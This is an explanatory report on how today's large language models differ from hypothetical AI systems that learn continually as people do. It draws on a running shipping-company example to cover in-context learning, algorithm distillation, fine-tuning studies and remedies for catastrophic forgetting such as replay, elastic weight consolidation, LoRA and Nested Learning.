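# How current LLMs differ from AI systems designed to learn and solve problems as people do

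## What are today's LLMs being compared with?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These systems write software, work on research mathematics and operate computers, but they learned to do so in a way that no person does, because nearly all of their learning took place in the developer's data centres before release.

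Some researchers hope to build a system that keeps learning from its own experience, acts on its own in physical and digital environments, and solves problems unlike any it has seen before. This report calls this hypothetical system a human-like learner. People disagree about whether LLMs are a different kind of system or are partway to becoming one. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But AGI is a loose term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Deciding whether LLMs count as AGI therefore settles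 little, and comparing them with a human-like learner one ability at a time is more useful.

### How developers make an LLM

For example, a shipping company might want an LLM to work on software that its staff wrote for booking freight and billing customers. The software's code and manuals have never appeared on the internet.

An LLM consists mostly of weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly the network's units act on one another. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, which store what the model learns in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software splits an enormous collection of text into tokens (often words or parts of words) and feeds them through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next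 more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t and p is the probability the network gave it. The average would be zero only if the network gave every actual token a probability of 1.

To get good at this, the model has to learn much more than spelling, including facts, programming languages and the usual ways of building a billing system. It doesn't learn about the shipping company's program, because that program wasn't in the text.

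A pretrained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it by training the same weights on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores came mostly from human preferences at first, but they increasingly come from automatic checks on tasks such as coding and mathematical proof, an approach researchers call RL with verifiable rewards. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this method, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article about rivals to LLMs in the publication Transformer. Most of the models' knowledge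 still comes from pretraining. The shipping company therefore gets a model that has had a lot of practice on other people's code.

The developer then releases the model with its weights fixed. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that the model learns "essentially nothing" from that point. They argue that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts. Engineers and data scientists gather the data, choose what to reward and decide the order of the training stages, and they have to build a new version when conditions drift away from the training data. The shipping company can pay to fine-tune a copy of the model on its own code. The copy's weights would then hold some information about the program, but they too would stay fixed, and would go out of date the next time the staff rewrote the billing module.

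### What a model with fixed weights can still do

Most companies instead put the information in the LLM's context window, which is cheaper. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. It consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user adds. If a programmer at the shipping company pastes in the manual, the model can start using the program's commands correctly within seconds. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned once the manual drops out of the window.

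The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives an LLM tools, memory files and a loop in which to act. The harness places a task in the context window, and the model outputs a command, such as one to open a source file. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the window, and this cycle repeats until the task is done. The harness can also save notes to a file and load them later. If a programmer corrects an assistant's mistake on Monday, the assistant may well avoid it on Tuesday, even though the model's weights have not changed.

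The harness can greatly change an LLM's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 percent with one that lets it keep that reasoning. A claim that LLMs cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

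### The human-like learner

A programmer who joins the shipping company, by contrast, reads the manual, tries a few test bookings, breaks one and asks a colleague why. After a year she knows which parts of the code to distrust, though nobody prepared a training set for her. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik make the same point with a toddler who has a new toy. The child may handle it at random, imitate another child, follow a parent's instructions, or imagine what else the toy could do, and switches between these ways of learning unaided. Their paper sketches an architecture that would do the same.

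The comparison covers three abilities. The first is continual learning, which means learning new skills and keeping them. The second is acting, which means choosing and carrying out a long series of steps, whether with a robot's arm or with files, browsers and databases. The third is solving novel problems, for which no stored method works. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system acquires skills for such problems. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. With a good harness, for example, an LLM at the shipping company might run dozens of commands to track down a bug unlike any in its training data, yet retain nothing of it in its weights.

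This report compares LLMs with people, without assuming that people can learn anything. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general, and they think AGI is a poor concept for describing where AI is going. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher, suggests in an interview with Transformer that people may simply be better at learning what matters in a human world. That is a fair reason not to treat the human way of learning as the only one.

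Steven Byrnes is a safety researcher who expects the most powerful future AI to resemble the brain more than it resembles an LLM. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives two examples of what such an AI could do that an LLM can't. In the first, the AI writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human intervention. He writes that if people were like current AIs, they could do narrow parts of this, but some other intelligent being (he suggests angels) would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. In the second, the AI takes control of an unfamiliar teleoperated (remotely controlled) robot and improves rapidly within a few hours. A person can do that with the brain they already have, without anyone running a research project first.

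These are Byrnes's criteria, and other researchers have not agreed on them. The business test is very hard, and hardly any individual would pass it, though Byrnes also has groups of people in mind. Passing depends on capital, law and luck as well as all three abilities, so an AI that failed might be missing any of these. The robot test is easier to interpret because it compares how fast an AI and a person learn one new skill. OpenAI's charter uses another standard, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a system could conceivably meet it while failing the robot test.

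### What makes a difference qualitative

A difference between LLMs and a human-like learner is qualitative if it would persist with more parameters (weights), data and computing power but the same learning algorithm. The learning algorithm means the whole procedure that turns data into weights, including when it runs and when it stops.

A difference of degree can be very large without meeting this condition. Suppose the shipping company's assistant gets one database query in five wrong, and each larger model gets fewer wrong. These errors may be expensive, but developers are reducing them by doing more of what they already do. A missing product feature, by contrast, can be fixed without changing the model. If the assistant can't look up last week's conversations because the vendor never built that feature, some extra code in the harness will fix it.

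Fixed weights seem to be a clear qualitative difference in mechanism. Even if a model were ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text, nothing that happened at the shipping company would change its weights if it were released in the same way. But the company cares about what the assistant can do. If notes and a long context window let it do everything that changing its weights would, the difference would be real but have little practical importance. Much of the dispute is about whether notes and context can do this.

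A qualitative difference may also be easy to remove. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances in AI into business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. If that breakthrough consisted of letting weights change during use, it would change the learning algorithm, so the difference would have been qualitative even if the research needed to remove it was modest. This distinction is somewhat vague, because developers have already added RL with verifiable rewards to pretraining and still call the result an LLM. Byrnes, by contrast, expects LLMs never to manage projects like his business example, whatever further training and software developers add, because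 he thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm.

Byrnes expects the differences to last as long as developers build on LLMs, and so does Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has started a company to pursue another design. Khoja and Hiscott expect researchers to remove the differences within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

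### Scoring LLMs ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure the gap across human abilities. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human abilities based on a century of statistical work on test results. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns 10 points to each. A score of 100 counts as AGI.

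| Ability | What the tasks test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
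| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the only one of the ten on which both models scored zero. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling a topic from yesterday's conversation or the plot of a film from last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. A new employee at the shipping company would manage all of them, but neither model earned a point for linking new facts, remembering the gist of events or exact recall.

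The zero on memory doesn't prove a qualitative difference, even though mathematics rose from 4 to 10 over the same period. On-the-spot reasoning and auditory processing also began at zero, and both rose. Both models also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, which is part of memory retrieval, but Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic's Claude models invent far less, so that zero seems to be a matter of degree. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4 in more than size. The memory score is still suggestive because the models' fixed weights would explain it.

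Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for relying on strength in one ability to cover for weakness in another, as when a company loads an entire codebase into the context window because the model can't remember it. They consider this workaround inefficient, and unworkable for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

The single total can hide serious gaps in particular abilities. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that cannot retain new information could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend reporting the whole profile because a system could score 90 with no long-term storage and still suffer from "amnesia". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies subscores instead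 of adding them, so a single zero brings the result close to zero. With that method, GPT-5's working memory score drops from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9 because its auditory subscore is zero.

The definition is also limited as a basis for comparing LLMs with a human-like learner. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and does not cover autonomous action, so it is little help in judging whether LLMs can act as people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that breadth across ten domains is not the same as transfer to novel conditions, and that the definition doesn't settle whether performance with prompting is enough. For example, it is unclear whether the shipping company's assistant would pass if it answered correctly only after someone had pasted in the manual.

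The scores are also getting old. On 19 August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Anyone can grade the newer models because the definition is a list of tasks, not a fixed dataset, but this also means that two graders could reach different totals.

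## Is learning from the context window the same as learning by changing weights?

Fine-tuning an LLM on a manual changes its weights, whereas putting the manual in the context window changes only the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while it runs. Either way, the shipping company's assistant starts using the right booking commands, so the results can look the same to a user. The dispute is over how much a model can learn from its context window, and whether that learning could replace the years of practice that make a person an expert.

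### How a model learns from its context window

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens when processing the current one. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores how well the current token's query matches each earlier token's key, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, D is the length of each list, and softmax converts the scores into shares.

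Suppose the shipping company's manual explains that the command HOLD suspends a booking, and a programmer asks how to suspend one. Roughly speaking, attention matches the tokens in the question to the tokens in that sentence of the manual and carries the information about HOLD forward to where the model writes its answer. Pretraining produced weights that do this well because a lot of human text introduces a name or rule and uses it later.

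In-context learning can also go beyond looking things up. Given the statements "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", a model can conclude that all troff are yomp, even though the words are invented. It couldn't have concluded this before reading the statements, so it is natural to say that it has learned something.

### Gradient descent inside a fixed network

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can get the same result using only its activations.

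For example, suppose the context window says that shipping one container costs $2,000 and shipping two costs $4,000, and then asks about three. A very simple model would predict the price y from the number of containers x with the formula y = wx, where w starts at zero. One step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where N is the number of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With prices in thousands of dollars and η = 0.4, the change is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The predicted price for three containers is now 2 × 3 = 6, or $6,000.

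You can get 6 without storing w. For each example, you multiply the price by the number of containers and by the 3 in the question. You then add the results and multiply the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6. An attention layer without the softmax can do this calculation if its keys hold the numbers of containers, its query holds the 3 and its values hold the prices.

von Oswald and colleagues proved this equivalence for problems with any number of inputs. They then trained small transformers on randomly generated problems, usually with ten examples each, to see whether the networks would find this solution by themselves. A trained network with one layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent, and networks with more layers matched more steps or did somewhat better. Nobody had programmed gradient descent into them.

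So a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm, at least a simple one. The study used simplified transformers, and its authors expected it to explain only part of what happens in a full one. Recent analyses, which *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, extend the idea to standard attention and to temporal-difference learning, which RL systems use to estimate how much reward to expect. But the number of layers limits the number of learning steps. At one step per layer, a transformer with a hundred layers could take about a hundred steps each time it runs, on a problem with a handful of adjustable numbers.

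### Learning by trial and error in the context window

Estimating a price from two examples is very different from acquiring a skill by practice. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to do something closer to practice. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its whole learning history on each. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from everything before it. Because behaviour improves over the course of a history, the transformer has to predict the improvement to predict the actions accurately. Finally, they fixed the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with its own attempts and rewards added to the context window as it went.

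In a task called Dark Room, an agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 moves to reach a hidden goal. It can see only its own coordinates. The trained transformer explored new rooms, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play failed in most of the environments, presumably because records of expert play don't show any learning for it to copy. To work well, the method needed a context window that held two to four whole attempts. The trained transformer needed less experience to learn than the RL algorithm it had copied.

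Byrnes is hesitant to take this result at face value, with good reason. Dark Room requires very little learning from a player who already knows its rules. Every room follows the same rules, and the transformer's weights already contain them when it enters a new room. It only has to find which of 81 squares is the goal, and one successful attempt is enough to find it. Learning a game with new rules, or one that depends heavily on chance, could take far more than a few attempts.

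Another of the experiments, which used ten simulated slot machines, is somewhat better evidence. During training, the better machines were odd-numbered 95 percent of the time, and the researchers reversed this for the test. The transformer still learned which machines to play nearly as well as the original algorithm did, so its training had taught it more than where the rewards usually were.

Later work has mostly tried to make algorithm distillation more efficient. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, found that the transformers also copy the faults of the algorithms they imitate, such as learning too gradually, and added a planning step to compensate. Long learning histories are another obstacle, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the length, and a history can run to millions of steps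 (*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, 2025).

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, handled long histories by training a second transformer to compress old experience into a small memory. They tested it on slot machines with an interruption halfway through. A transformer with a short context window lost what it had learned before the interruption and had to start exploring again. The one with the compressed memory continued where it had left off, even when the interruption was four times as long as any in its training. But their other tasks were nine-by-nine grids and simple movements of a simulated robot arm, so after four years of work the method was still being used on problems much like the original ones. This fits Byrnes's doubts, although small academic experiments are weak evidence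 of what a large company could achieve.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes has a general argument that no system trained by imitation, as LLMs are in pretraining, can copy a continual learner. It goes as follows:

1. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Atari games by trial and error, starts with random weights and plays the game Breakout. Its training program updates the weights a million times, and it gets better and better.
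2. A transformer trains on the record of all this by predicting the Q-network's next move, much as an LLM predicts the next token.
3. The developers fix the transformer's weights and let it play by itself.
4. To imitate the Q-network as a learner, the transformer has to keep improving in the way the Q-network would. The Q-network improves by changing its weights, but the transformer has only its activations to work with.
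5. Training finds whichever transformer comes closest to the Q-network. Byrnes thinks that none comes close to reproducing a different large learning algorithm over millions of updates.

Byrnes contrasts the transformer with an ideal imitation learner that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical procedure that searches through all computable algorithms. One of those algorithms is the Q-network together with its rule for updating weights. Given enough data, the ideal learner would settle on that algorithm and could then predict everything the Q-network would later learn. No real computer could carry out this search. Training a transformer searches only among the things it can do with fixed weights, and he thinks that letting it write out long chains of reasoning doesn't change this.

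Byrnes applies the same argument to people. An LLM might be good at imitating a man called Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years creating a new field.

The argument is about what is practical. In principle, a transformer could write down every weight of a Q-network and work out each update by hand, but this would take far too long. An LLM with a good harness could more easily write a training program and run it. The shipping company's assistant could train a small network to forecast freight prices this way. Byrnes would say that the learning then comes from the program, which changes weights, rather than from imitation.

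A transformer might also reach the same level of skill without copying how another system got there, as one did in Dark Room, where it learned faster than the algorithm it had imitated. So the argument that LLMs will fall short holds only if some skills require a very long series of updates, each building on the last.

Byrnes uses several thought experiments to argue that such skills exist. In one, an LLM's context window contains a giant textbook on a new science, wildly different from anything in the training data. He asks whether the LLM could understand, criticise and build on the science, and answers "absolutely not". Another uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes powerful future AI. Byrnes argues that if the geniuses were like people and someone sealed the data centre for the equivalent of 100 years,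 they would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't think LLMs with fixed weights could do this, however long their context windows were, but he allows that future LLMs might match what the human geniuses could do in a minute.

He also argues that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5. These comparisons are less convincing. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, so notes help people less than they might help a system that can take in a whole book. And GPT-2 was bad at learning from context, so its limits don't show how far a strong model could get.

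### Replies to the argument

Some people reply that a transformer with fixed weights is not too limited to stand in for another learner, because in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, the general rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Gradient descent may also approximate it, according to a similar conjecture. If both claims are right, the two kinds of learning approximate the same ideal, and the difference between them is how closely they do so.

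Byrnes answers that Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with, and that the right one here is far outside the range a transformer can represent. A result from Ma and colleagues helps to show what is at stake. They proved that a perfectly trained algorithm-distillation model would choose its actions according to

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where a is an action, x is the history so far, and the sum runs over every task M in the training distribution. P(M | x) is the probability that the model is facing task M, and P(a | x, M) is the probability that the original algorithm would take action a on that task. So the model works out which task it probably faces and then does what the original learner would have done. If the training distribution gives a task zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. And to calculate P(a | x, M) after a million updates,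 the model would have to know what the original learner does after a million updates, which is exactly what Byrnes thinks a transformer can't compute.

The formula describes a perfect model, but real models can generalise beyond their training tasks, as they did with the slot machines. LLMs have also trained on an enormous range of human problems. The Bayesian reply is therefore fairly strong for new combinations of familiar things, such as another company's booking software, but much weaker for a science unlike anything in the training data.

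Others argue that new knowledge doesn't have to be in the weights, because a harness can keep it in notes and databases. When there are many stored documents, the usual method is retrieval, in which software searches them for passages related to the current question and adds those passages to the context window. In principle, the database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet.

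Byrnes responds by distinguishing information from knowledge. He thinks a database keeps track of what is going on, whereas continual learning can install new ways of understanding the world. The distinction is hard to apply, since textbooks contain plenty of knowledge. But a stored passage is only useful if the model can understand it once it is in the context window, so a model that could not learn the new science from one textbook would gain little from storing a thousand. Notes also leave things out. If the assistant writes "don't simplify the rounding function" without the reason, it may well simplify the function a month later, when the instruction no longer seems to make sense.

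Amodei has suggested that longer context windows may be enough. His view is compatible with Byrnes's claim about Q-networks, but implies that most valuable work doesn't need that kind of learning. This is reasonable for many jobs. A programmer at the shipping company, for example, needs skills that an LLM already has and facts about one program, most of which are in documents. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning, also suggests that an LLM can learn much of what it needs from context in small unfamiliar games. Amodei's suggestion is less persuasive for a century in a sealed data centre, where later discoveries would depend on many earlier ones.

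### Learning new material from context

All three replies assume that models learn well from what is in the context window. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Specialists spent about 20 hours writing each context and its tasks. They invented legal systems and programming languages, altered existing facts, and drew on obscure or very recent material. In one example, the model has to use the technical documentation for a fictional drone delivery service to translate an operator's requests into commands. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. Each of the 1,899 tasks has a checklist for marking the answer.

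The ten leading models in the study solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. Without the contexts, the success rate was below 1 percent, so the models must have learned something from what they read. They did worst, averaging 11.8 percent, on tasks where they had to discover a pattern in experimental data or work within a simulated environment. Many failures happened because the models ignored information in the context.

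A longer window would not have fixed this, because all the material already fitted. Better ways of organising it don't seem to help much either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for handling the contexts gave limited gains over putting everything in the prompt. It also traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or the context, so the models had been given nearly everything they needed.

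CL-bench is a rough, small-scale version of Byrnes's textbook, and the scores were poor. But GPT-5.1 is an old model, and developers often reduce faults like ignoring instructions with more training. An invented legal system also has a lot in common with real ones, so even a high score would not prove that a model could learn a wholly new science. Nor can the benchmark show whether changing the weights would have worked better, because that requires teaching a model the same material both ways.

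### Fine-tuning on the same material

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two kinds of learning in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on made-up facts or put the facts in its context window, then asked questions that required it to draw conclusions from those facts.

One dataset, made up of descriptions of fictional celebrities, tests for a known weakness in LLMs called the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't name A's son. For some of the celebrities, the training examples always gave the name before the description, and the test required the model to produce the name from the description. The fine-tuned model got almost none of these right, while the model with the examples in its context window got nearly all of them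 right. The model using context also did much better on syllogisms such as the one about glon, yomp and troff.

Context's advantage was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. The researchers took 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. This time fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answers. Context still did better overall, but it barely helped with categories the model had only one fact about. With the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the window, because the model did worse with more.

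These results suggest that training a model on something does not always produce deeper understanding than having the model read it. When facts are in its context window, a model can apply all the reasoning that its weights already support. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to teach it to reproduce the sentences without inferring what follows from them.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result using different material, invented grammars that generate strings of symbols. They showed example strings to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, then checked whether the models gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. When the models learned from up to 32 examples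 in context, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also usually scored higher when both methods had the same number of examples, and its lead grew as the number rose. On altered versions of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only when the change was slight.

The models in this study were small and had not been trained to follow instructions. But another finding supports Byrnes's worry about material far from the training data. Learning from context worked worst when the grammar used tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens.

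The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Lampinen and colleagues mostly asked models to reason from a limited number of facts, which is more like the case of the shipping company's manual. Ghosh and colleagues asked them to absorb a pattern from many examples, which is probably more like learning a trade through years of practice. For learning from many examples, the evidence favours changing the weights.

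Combining learning from context with fine-tuning may work better than either alone. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, then fine-tuned it on the facts and these conclusions. The fine-tuned model could answer without the facts in its context window, and in many cases it did better than the model that had them there.

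## Can an LLM keep learning after release without losing what it knew?

The fine-tuning experiments described so far taught a model one body of material and then tested it. The shipping company would have to repeat the training many times, because its staff keep rewriting the billing module, adding routes and changing the customs forms. Each round would alter weights the model also uses for everything else. Neural networks are bad at this kind of continual learning.

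### How new training damages an old skill

Suppose a tiny model quotes prices for the company, in thousands of dollars, with the formula

price = w₁ × containers + w₂ × refrigerated containers

Task A is to price one ordinary container, which costs $2,000. Training on it sets w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at zero. Task B is to price one refrigerated container, which costs $5,000. A refrigerated container counts in both terms, so both inputs are 1 and the model predicts 2 + 0 = 2, which is 3 too low. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so both weights rise by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes them to w₁ = 3.5 and w₂ = 1.5. The model now prices the refrigerated container correctly, but its price for the ordinary container has risen from the correct $2,000 to $3,500.

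The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 would get both prices right. Training on task B alone doesn't find them, because many pairs of numbers add up to 5 and task B's data doesn't favour the pair that also suits task A. The same thing happens in an LLM, where billions of weights each contribute to many skills. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, reports that it is just as inevitable in modern LLMs. Some evidence suggests that larger LLMs forget more, in which case scale alone would not solve the problem.

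Developers now release LLMs with fixed weights, which prevents forgetting entirely. Researchers call a model's resistance to unwanted change "stability" and its capacity to learn new things "plasticity", and increasing one usually reduces the other. *What AI Still Doesn't Know* (Young, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described this trade-off and noted that even keeping a model up to date on tax law is surprisingly difficult. The shipping company has the same problem. When the price of a container goes up, the model should lose the old price but keep its ability to write an invoice. However, the new price contains no information about which of the two gradient descent may overwrite.

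### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity without becoming more stable. In a 2024 Nature paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement learning problems. The networks gradually got worse at learning each new task, until they learned no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers. This problem is separate from catastrophic forgetting because it impairs learning on new tasks, not performance on old ones.

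The researchers found that networks kept learning if the training algorithm continually reset a small share of the least-used units to random values. The experiments didn't involve LLMs, and a company that fine-tunes a model a few times may never run into the problem. A model that learned on the job for years might, because it would go through far more updates.

### The two-speed account of human memory

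People forget things too, but usually gradually. An influential account in neuroscience explains this with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. It uses groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't overwrite the others. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes slowly and extracts general rules from many experiences. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent memories and the cortex gradually absorbs them. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Language Models Need Sleep* that this transfer reorganises the new knowledge and connects it to what the person already knows, rather than just copying it.

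On the first day, a pricing model built this way would record the refrigerated container's price as a separate entry. Its slow system would then train on that price together with the old ones, in small steps, until it reached w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

An LLM's context window and weights are something like the two systems, but the LLM has no way to move anything from one to the other. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

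The two-speed account simplifies the brain. *Nested Learning* notes that recent research finds memory spread across many regions. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, pointed out in an interview published by the company that people also need a lot of repetition to learn most things. But the account has influenced most of the methods described below, which is why many of them have a fast part and a slow part.

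### Replay, protected weights and added capacity

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. In the pricing model, following the step on task B with a step on task A lowers w₁ from 3.5 to 2.75, and continuing to alternate brings the weights closer and closer to 2 and 3. LLM developers do something similar when they mix old data with new. But replay takes computing time to retrain the model on what it has already learned, and it requires the old data or a good imitation of it. The shipping company has its own records but not the text the developer used to pretrain the model.

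Another approach protects the weights that matter most to the old task. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the new task's error, so that training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Ordinary containers don't involve w₂ at all, so F₂ is 0, while F₁ is 1. Training can move w₂ freely but pays for moving w₁, and it ends at exactly 2 and 3.

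Protecting an old value causes trouble when that value is out of date. Suppose the company raises the price of an ordinary container to $2,500. If L is half the squared error and λ is 9, the model settles on w₁ = 2.05 and quotes $2,050. With a weaker penalty, it could learn the new price but would also forget more of everything else.

Developers can also leave the old weights alone and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular way to do this with LLMs, attaches a pair of thin matrices to a large frozen one and trains only the pair. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, whereas the added pair might have 65,536. Removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly. While attached, they can still disturb other skills, because their output is added to that of the frozen weights. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes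 in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a clumsy way to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

Continual learning can work well when a model has one narrow job. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning methods on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations, and the prediction models had to learn each new one while staying accurate on those still in production. These methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The models' task stayed the same as the products changed, whereas an assistant at the shipping company would have to learn many different kinds of tasks.

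### Weights that change at different speeds

Google announced Nested Learning in November 2025 as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting (Behrouz and Mirrokni, *Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025). A transformer works at two extreme speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token, while the layers that store most of its knowledge never change after training. Hope, the model Google built to test the idea, adds a chain of blocks between these extremes that update at different rates. One block might update ten times for each update of the next. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep information longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower block may still have it, so the model can partly recover it.

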